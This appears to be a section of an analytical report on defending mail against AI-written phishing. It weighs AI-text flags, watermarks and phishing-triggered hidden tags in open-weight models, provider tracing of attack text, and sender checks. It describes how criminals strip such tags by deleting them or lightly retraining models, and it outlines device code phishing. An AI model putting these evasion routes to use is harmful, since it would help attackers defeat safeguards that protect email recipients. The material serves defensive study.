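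The system could not detect clicks outside the laboratory's network or links to encrypted sites, and most sites are now encrypted. It missed one successful attack because the fake page was on Dropbox, whose host name had a good reputation. Attackers have since moved more pages to trusted services. KnowBe4 found a copy of Microsoft's login page on Base44, a service that builds websites from text prompts. The page's address had its own prefix in front of Base44's name, so a system that counts visits to the full host name would still have treated it as new.

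Evidence about senders is weakening too. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes an attacker who wrote to more than 30 estate agents at one company, each time from a different real mailbox and about a different property. Estate agents routinely hear from strangers, so an unfamiliar sender is weak evidence of an attack. In one thread, the link to a supposed video meeting was a genuine google.com address that redirected elsewhere. Proofpoint recommends analysing what a message tries to make the recipient do, and sells a product that does this. Flagging AI-written text would not solve this problem, because honest house-hunters can also ask a chatbot to write their enquiries.

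### Groups in which AI writing is rare

An AI flag is stronger evidence of an attack where honest people seldom use AI. Pew found that AI text was much less common on university and government web pages than on company pages, which suggests that such groups exist. For example, an agency might forbid its staff to draft with AI, or a payments department might send all its notices from fixed forms. The table gives the flag's likelihood ratio when attackers use AI for 80% of their messages and the signal catches 95% of AI-written text.

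| Benign AI share in the group | Signal flags 0.1% of human text | Signal flags 1% of human text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 760 | 76 |
| 1% | 72 | 39 |
| 5% | 16 | 13 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.8 |

In these groups the detector's accuracy matters again, because much of the benign flag rate comes from human text wrongly flagged as AI. With a likelihood ratio of 72, a flag would raise the probability of an attack in the bank-details example from 33% to 97%. Without other evidence, if one in 10,000 messages is an attack, a flagged message would still have less than a 1% chance of being one.

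Mail between colleagues is a natural place to combine provenance with other evidence. When an attacker has taken over an employee's account, the sender's name and address are genuine, so some of the usual evidence is missing. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study at a large organisation, suggests that future work explore tagging emails that a detector attributes to a language model, so that recipients read them more carefully. It also warns that an aggressive detector could flag legitimate mail. If half of an organisation's staff polish their emails with AI, most tagged emails would come from honest colleagues.

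A ban on AI does not guarantee that little legitimate email is AI-written. Employees may use a translation or grammar tool without thinking of it as AI, or forward an AI-written offer from a supplier. An attacker who has read the mailbox can also imitate how employees write to avoid sounding like a chatbot.

The advantage can fade quickly. If a group's AI share started at 1% and grew at the pace Visokay and colleagues estimated for English web pages, the ratio would fall from 72 to about 7 within a year. A team that tuned its rule on last year's mail would have to repeat the measurement to notice the drop.

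The narrowest group is a single correspondent. A supplier whose last 200 emails show no sign of AI use probably uses it for less than 1.5% of them, so a flagged email with new bank details would stand out. But an honest clerk's first use of a chatbot will also raise an alert. Ho and colleagues report that earlier attempts to detect impostors by comparing emails with a sender's usual habits, including writing style, had false-positive rates of 1% to 10%. At the laboratory, a 1% rate would have produced more than 2,500 alerts a day.

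### Watermark checks in phishing filters

Several researchers have proposed that phishing filters also test for watermarks. Brissett and Wall (2025) tried a simple version in *Machine Learning and Watermarking for Accurate Detection of AI-Generated Phishing Emails*. They took 1,000 WormGPT-written phishing emails from Greco and colleagues' collection and 1,000 legitimate human-written emails. They added a visible tag containing the word "WATERMARK" to each phishing email as a stand-in for a real watermark.

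| Method | Accuracy without the tag | Accuracy with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 99.65% | 99.75% |
| K-means, which sorts texts into groups without labels | 82.25% | 100% |

Logistic regression improved only slightly, making one error in 400 emails where its earlier error rate would have produced 1.4 on average. K-means scored perfectly because, in this set-up, every AI-written email was phishing and every legitimate email was human-written. This made m 100% and b 0%, so the tag identified phishing by definition. If a third of the legitimate emails had been AI-written and tagged, a rule that treated the tag as a sign of phishing would have flagged all of those too.

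Brissett and Wall also tried a less artificial mark, replacing common words with synonyms. Logistic regression then reached 98.5%, slightly less than without any mark. This shows that a filter can learn to recognise such substitutions, but the test again included no harmless AI-written mail, which the mark could cause the filter to misclassify.

The experiment also assumed that attackers' text carries a mark. Since attackers can choose tools that add none, a filter trained on real mail might learn to treat a mark as weak evidence that a message is safe. An attacker could exploit that by asking a mainstream assistant to polish a harmless-looking draft, then adding the dangerous link.

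## Designs that change what is marked, who checks, or what is asked

A mark on all AI-written text is weak evidence of a threat, because honest senders' text carries it too. Other designs avoid that weakness. A model could mark only the phishing emails it writes, or a provider could trace an attack after someone has recognised it. A security team could use a detector to estimate how much of its mail is AI-written without judging any single message. A gateway could also check who sent a message instead of how it was written.

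### Marking only phishing text

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its maker can't monitor its use. *Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that makers train such models before release to add a hidden tag whenever someone asks for a phishing email. In the main tests, the tag is a zero-width space, an invisible character, after "Dear" or "Subject". An email gateway can find it with a simple text search. This search took less than a second on the test emails, while a language model took five to seven minutes to judge them.

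The gateway puts in a message and learns whether a participating model wrote it in answer to a phishing request. Honest AI-written mail should carry no tag, so the benign AI share drops out of the formula:

likelihood ratio = (share of malicious messages from participating models × tag rate on phishing) ÷ (share of harmless messages from participating models × wrong-tag rate)

Pang and colleagues tested three kinds of training on LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5. The base version learns from example replies, the core version from pairs of a better and a worse reply, and the pro version from a reward for tagging at the right moment. Core and pro stay closer to the original model, which makes the change harder for a criminal to notice.

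| Version | Phishing tagged, request says "phishing email" | Harmless text correctly left untagged | Phishing tagged, request avoids the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0.4–14% |
| Core | 67% in one LLaMA 2 setting | under 20% on LLaMA 3 | 35–99% |
| Pro | over 90% at higher settings | over 90% at higher settings | 29–55% |

The base version's rate falls sharply in the last column because its training included phishing requests that avoided the phrase, with untagged replies. Pang and colleagues included these to teach the model to react only to the phrase. On LLaMA 3, the core version reaches 82–99% in that column, but it also tags more than 80% of harmless text, so its likelihood ratio there is at most about 1.2.

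A figure of "nearly 100%" on harmless text is too vague for a gateway. The table below assumes a million messages, all written by participating models, of which 1,000 are malicious.

| Version and assumed wrong-tag rate | Attacks tagged | Harmless messages tagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| Base, 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Base, 1%, attackers avoid the phrase | 140 | 9,990 | 1.4% |
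| Pro, 10% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| Core on LLaMA 3, 80% | 990 | 799,200 | 0.12% |

If AI wrote every message, a perfect AI detector would flag all one million and have a precision of 0.1%. The base version would be about 90 times as precise, even with a wrong-tag rate of 1%. To show that the wrong-tag rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless texts with none tagged. Pang and colleagues had 1,000 harmless emails, which they had expanded with GPT-4 from about 500 marketing messages and used for training.

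A sample of marketing emails also leaves out the harmless requests most likely to trigger the tag. For example, someone who asks a model to write a warning to colleagues about a phishing email uses the trigger phrase. A security officer who requests a fake phishing email for a staff exercise gets a message that is correctly tagged but harmless.

In practice, participating models would write only some of the mail. If they wrote 30% of attacks and 10% of harmless messages, the base version with a 1% wrong-tag rate would tag 297 attacks and 999 harmless messages, a precision of 23%. It would miss the other 703 attacks. If criminals moved to other models until the participating ones wrote only 1% of attacks, precision would fall to 1%.

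Criminals can also use a tagged model without leaving the tag in their emails. Pang and colleagues retrained their tagged models lightly on 250 untagged phishing emails, and detection of the invisible character fell by more than 30%. Deleting the character from the finished email is even easier. They therefore tried a subtler tag, a slight shift in word choice, which survived retraining better. But it identified only 71–85% of the phishing, and reading it requires running the model on every email, which they consider impractical at scale. They also acknowledge that a criminal who knows about a tag can easily train it away. A tag would be hard to keep secret if thousands of gateways had to look for it.

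Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, spread the mark over the whole text. They trained the small model LLaMA-3.2-1B to imitate a watermarked copy of itself on harmful content and its original, unmarked version on everything else. They then tricked it into answering 300 harmful requests. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test flagged half of the 200-token answers and less than 1% of the model's ordinary text.

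At these rates, if every attack came from this model, the test would flag 500 of 1,000 attacks and 9,990 harmless messages, a precision of 4.8%. The 1% false positive rate comes from chance, so it would stay the same however many honest people used the model. But the training data covered harmful content in general, and the model might not classify a polite request to update bank details as harmful.

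Gloaguen and colleagues designed the method mainly so that a company could recognise its own model behind someone else's service. For that purpose they could combine up to 1,000 answers, and they detected the mark even after further training, but a gateway has only one email to test. Gloaguen and colleagues say watermarks for open-weight models are not yet fit for deployment, because they lower text quality and fade when users retrain the model for innocent reasons. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested a watermark designed to resist retraining. At a 5% false-positive rate, it was still detectable in 70% of texts after 300 training steps and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best older method. *OpenStamp* (2026) builds the mark into the layer that turns the model's calculations into words, and reports better resistance to retraining and paraphrasing than earlier methods.

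In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) train a model to output a special token whenever it writes something harmful or is about to. A company that runs the model on its own servers could use the token to stop the reply or review the account, but a criminal running a private copy could filter the token out.

### Tracing a known attack to an account

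A provider that keeps its customers' text can search it for a message already known to be malicious and find any account with matching text. The rarity of attacks no longer matters, because the match isn't used to decide whether the message is dangerous. The number of accounts that might have produced the same text by coincidence matters instead.

Let π be the probability that the attacker used this provider and s the chance that the search finds the right account if so. If N accounts each have a chance r of an accidental match, then roughly

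share of matches that are right = πs ÷ (πs + Nr)

Suppose π is 30%, s is 90% and the provider has 100 million accounts. If one account in a million has produced a stock phrase, a search for it returns about 100 wrong accounts, and a given match is right 0.3% of the time. If the rate is one in a billion, a match is right 73% of the time, and at one in 100 billion it is right 99.6% of the time. A search for "Please find the invoice attached" therefore would not identify the source, but a search for an exactly copied 300-word letter almost certainly would.

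Several matches to one account are stronger evidence than a single match. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account, linked to the pro-Russian network Rybar, that produced seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. In another operation, the published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, except that someone had removed the em-dashes. A search for shared sentences would have found the article even though that edit would have hidden it from a search for exact copies of the whole text.

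In these cases OpenAI mostly started with suspicious accounts and worked toward published text, whereas a victim starts with an email. One investigation, however, began with a lead from Meta about an influence operation in Africa. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists similar starting points for its team: detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources.

AI providers usually respond to misuse by closing accounts. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Google (2026) reported disabling accounts associated with attackers who had used AI to create realistic phishing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes banning a group of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing, among other things.

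A provider can find evidence in a user's account that is not available to a mail gateway. OpenAI reported that workers in a romance scam run from Cambodia used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate between supervisors and workers, and estimate how much money they could still take from each victim. One user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. But the provider often cannot tell what happened next. OpenAI found draft emails inviting US officials to paid consultations with a supposed Hong Kong firm, and could not tell whether anyone had sent them. A mail gateway has the delivered message but not the prompt, so each side has evidence that the other could use.

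A match does not prove that the account's owner is the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The records for that key would have pointed to the company that lost it.

A careless search could also return the victims of a scam. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. Many of these people presumably paste the suspicious message into the chat, so a provider must compare the text only with what its model wrote. Even then, the search could return a victim's chat, because the model may repeat a scam to explain it.

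Criminals who use another model leave no record for the provider to search. The romance scammers used OpenAI's services, but a user linked to Chinese law enforcement appears to have used other models after ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against a Japanese politician. Weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models, and the user's other reports mentioned locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen.

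Honest customers also lose some privacy under tracing, because a provider cannot know in advance whose text it will need and so has to keep everyone's. A provider with 100 million accounts that banned 832 a year would hold the records of about 120,000 other accounts for each one it banned. Those records also contain other people's details. The Cambodian scammers' status reports, for example, listed each victim and the sum the scammers hoped to extract.

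Keeping records for a shorter time limits the harm of a leak, but it also limits tracing. A company that pays a fake invoice may not notice until the real supplier complains a month or two later, and a provider that keeps text for only 30 days would have deleted it by then. The provider could instead keep only hashes, short codes computed from overlapping runs of words. These would still match a lightly edited copy and would reveal less if stolen. But anyone allowed to query them could test whether an innocent person's letter came from the provider's model, so the provider would have to require evidence of an attack before answering.

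### Measuring the AI share of a stream

A team can run a detector over a random sample of its mail and record only the total number of flags. It can then estimate how much of the mail is AI-written by correcting the flagged share for the detector's false-positive and false-negative rates, as in the earlier estimates for web pages. The team does not block any message or suspect any sender based on a flag, so precision does not matter for this use.

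Suppose the detector flags 20% of 10,000 messages, catches 95% of AI-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human-written text. Correcting for these error rates, an estimated 20.2% of the messages are AI-written, give or take 0.8 points for sampling error. The detector has wrongly flagged about 80 human-written messages and missed about 100 AI-written ones, so the errors nearly cancel and the flagged total is close to the number of AI-written messages. If the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 3%, the corrected share could range from 21.1% down to 18.5%, and running the detector on more messages would not narrow that range.

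Changes over time are less sensitive to this uncertainty. If both error rates stay the same,

change in the true share = change in the flagged share ÷ (t − f)

where t and f are, as before, the flag rates on AI-written and human-written text. A rise from 12% to 20% in flagged mail means a true rise of 8.5 points if f is 1% and 8.7 points if it is 3%.

Defenders need to know how the AI-written share is changing in both harmless and malicious mail. Suppose attackers' AI share rises from 30% to 50% over a year, and honest senders' from 10% to 35%. The highest possible likelihood ratio of an AI flag would fall from 3 to 1.4, even though a report on attackers alone would make AI signs look more useful for finding attacks.

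Security teams can also use the same figures to decide how much harmless AI-written mail to include when training a filter, and to plan staff training, since advice to look for spelling mistakes protects fewer people as attackers use models to polish their English. A sudden jump in the figures, like the one Hoxhunt saw in December 2025, is a reason to search stored mail for a new campaign.

A rising AI share among attacks does not mean that the attacks do more damage. The Rybar-linked account produced tweets from one prompt, and X counted more than 150,000 views for one posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, but 57 for another posted by an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the size of the audience probably mattered more than the use of AI.

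Trends are also noisy when attacks are rare. With 200 business email compromise messages a month and an AI share around 14%, chance alone can move the flagged share by about seven points from one month to the next. To detect a smaller change, a company would probably have to pool several months of data or combine its counts with other companies' counts.

The method is unreliable when something other than AI use changes. If an update lets the detector catch more text, the chart rises even though senders have changed nothing. A team can guard against this by running a fixed set of texts of known origin through every new version. A new template from one large sender can have the same effect, so the team should count each template once or report the number of distinct senders. An estimate for a very small group also comes close to an accusation. For example, reporting that the detector flagged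 every message from a three-person department implicates all three people.

### Checking the sender

Sender checks use the address, the technical route of a message and the action it requests to test whether senders are who they claim to be. The shares of malicious and legitimate email written by AI don't affect the result, because a fake address is fake whether a person or a model wrote the email.

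Much of this is automatic for domains. The owner of a domain publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail (SPF) and a key for checking a signature on each message (DKIM). In a third record, DMARC, the owner specifies what receivers should do when neither check supports the address the reader sees. Gmail and Yahoo have required all three from bulk senders since 2024.

Suppose 30% of attacks fake someone else's domain and fail these checks, and 0.1% of harmless messages also fail because of forwarding or a faulty set-up. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, 23% of the failures would be attacks, whether honest senders used AI for 2% of their mail or 90%. If half of the attackers who fake domains switched to a method that passes the checks, precision would fall to 13%, and the screen would catch 15% of attacks instead of 30%.

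Switching is easy for an attacker who doesn't need a particular domain. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to research and register domains and set up the servers that sent its phishing mail. Such mail can pass every domain check because the group owns the domain. The supposed Hong Kong consultancy in OpenAI's report likewise had its own website and staff profiles on LinkedIn.

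A gateway can also compare the sender's claimed identity with facts it already holds. *PiMRef* (2025) found that phishing emails that a model had tailored to the victim's profile got past nearly all the commercial and academic detectors it tested. The paper's alternative checks an email's claims about its sender against a knowledge base. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, PiMRef did equally badly on human-written and AI-written text, but the test collections lacked some of the sender information available to a real gateway. Identity checks have done better on complete mail, as in the tests by Cidon and colleagues.

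All of these checks assume that the attacker is outside the account being imitated. Microsoft's example from August 2025 started from a small business's hijacked mailbox, so the address was genuine. The Russian group that Anthropic describes took over mailboxes through *device code phishing*. The attacker starts a sign-in on their own device, receives a short code, and persuades the victim to enter it on the real sign-in page. The mail service then gives the attacker's device access. Because the victim signs in on the real page, a filter has no fake page to detect.

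The group obtained mail from at least eight organisations in this way, including a national prosecutor's office, and registered its own devices with victims' organisations to keep access. Another operation in the same report collected over 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. These cases involved data theft, but an attacker with this kind of access can often send mail too. A message from such an account would pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC and come from a familiar sender. The account's sign-in history might still show a new device or country, but only the organisation that runs the account can see it.

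For payments, the strongest check is outside email. When a supplier asks for money to go to a new account, an employee calls the supplier on a number already on file before the request. The company does this for every such request, so there is no flag and therefore no false-positive rate or precision to calculate. At the average loss of $137,000 per victim reported by the FBI, a $10 call pays for itself if more than one request in about 13,700 is a fraud that would otherwise succeed. Such requests are a tiny part of all mail, so the total cost stays small even in a large company.

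The call protects only if the attacker does not control the other end. A reply by email reaches the attacker if the supplier's mailbox has been compromised, and a phone number in the message may be the attacker's own. A video call is not safe either. One of the accounts behind the supposed consultancy asked ChatGPT how to install FaceFusion, a face-swapping program, and wanted its live mode. Documents can also mislead. OpenAI found that scammers posing as lawyers had used its models to make a fake New York State Bar membership card. Checking the bar's own register would have been a better test than examining the card.

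### The designs side by side

| Design | Term it changes | What must be true | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag only phishing text | Replaces the benign AI share with the share of harmless mail that participating models wrongly tag | Criminals use participating models and leave the tag intact | Rewording the request, deleting the tag or retraining the model |
| Trace a known attack | Removes the prevalence of attacks; accidental matches among accounts take its place | The attacker used this provider, which still has the text | Other or locally run models, stolen access keys, deleted records |
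| Measure the AI share | None for a single message; estimates the benign and malicious AI shares | The detector's error rates are known and stable | A new detector version or template looks like a trend |
| Check the sender | Makes both flag rates independent of AI use | The attacker is outside the account or company they imitate | Hijacked genuine accounts and real domains of fake companies |
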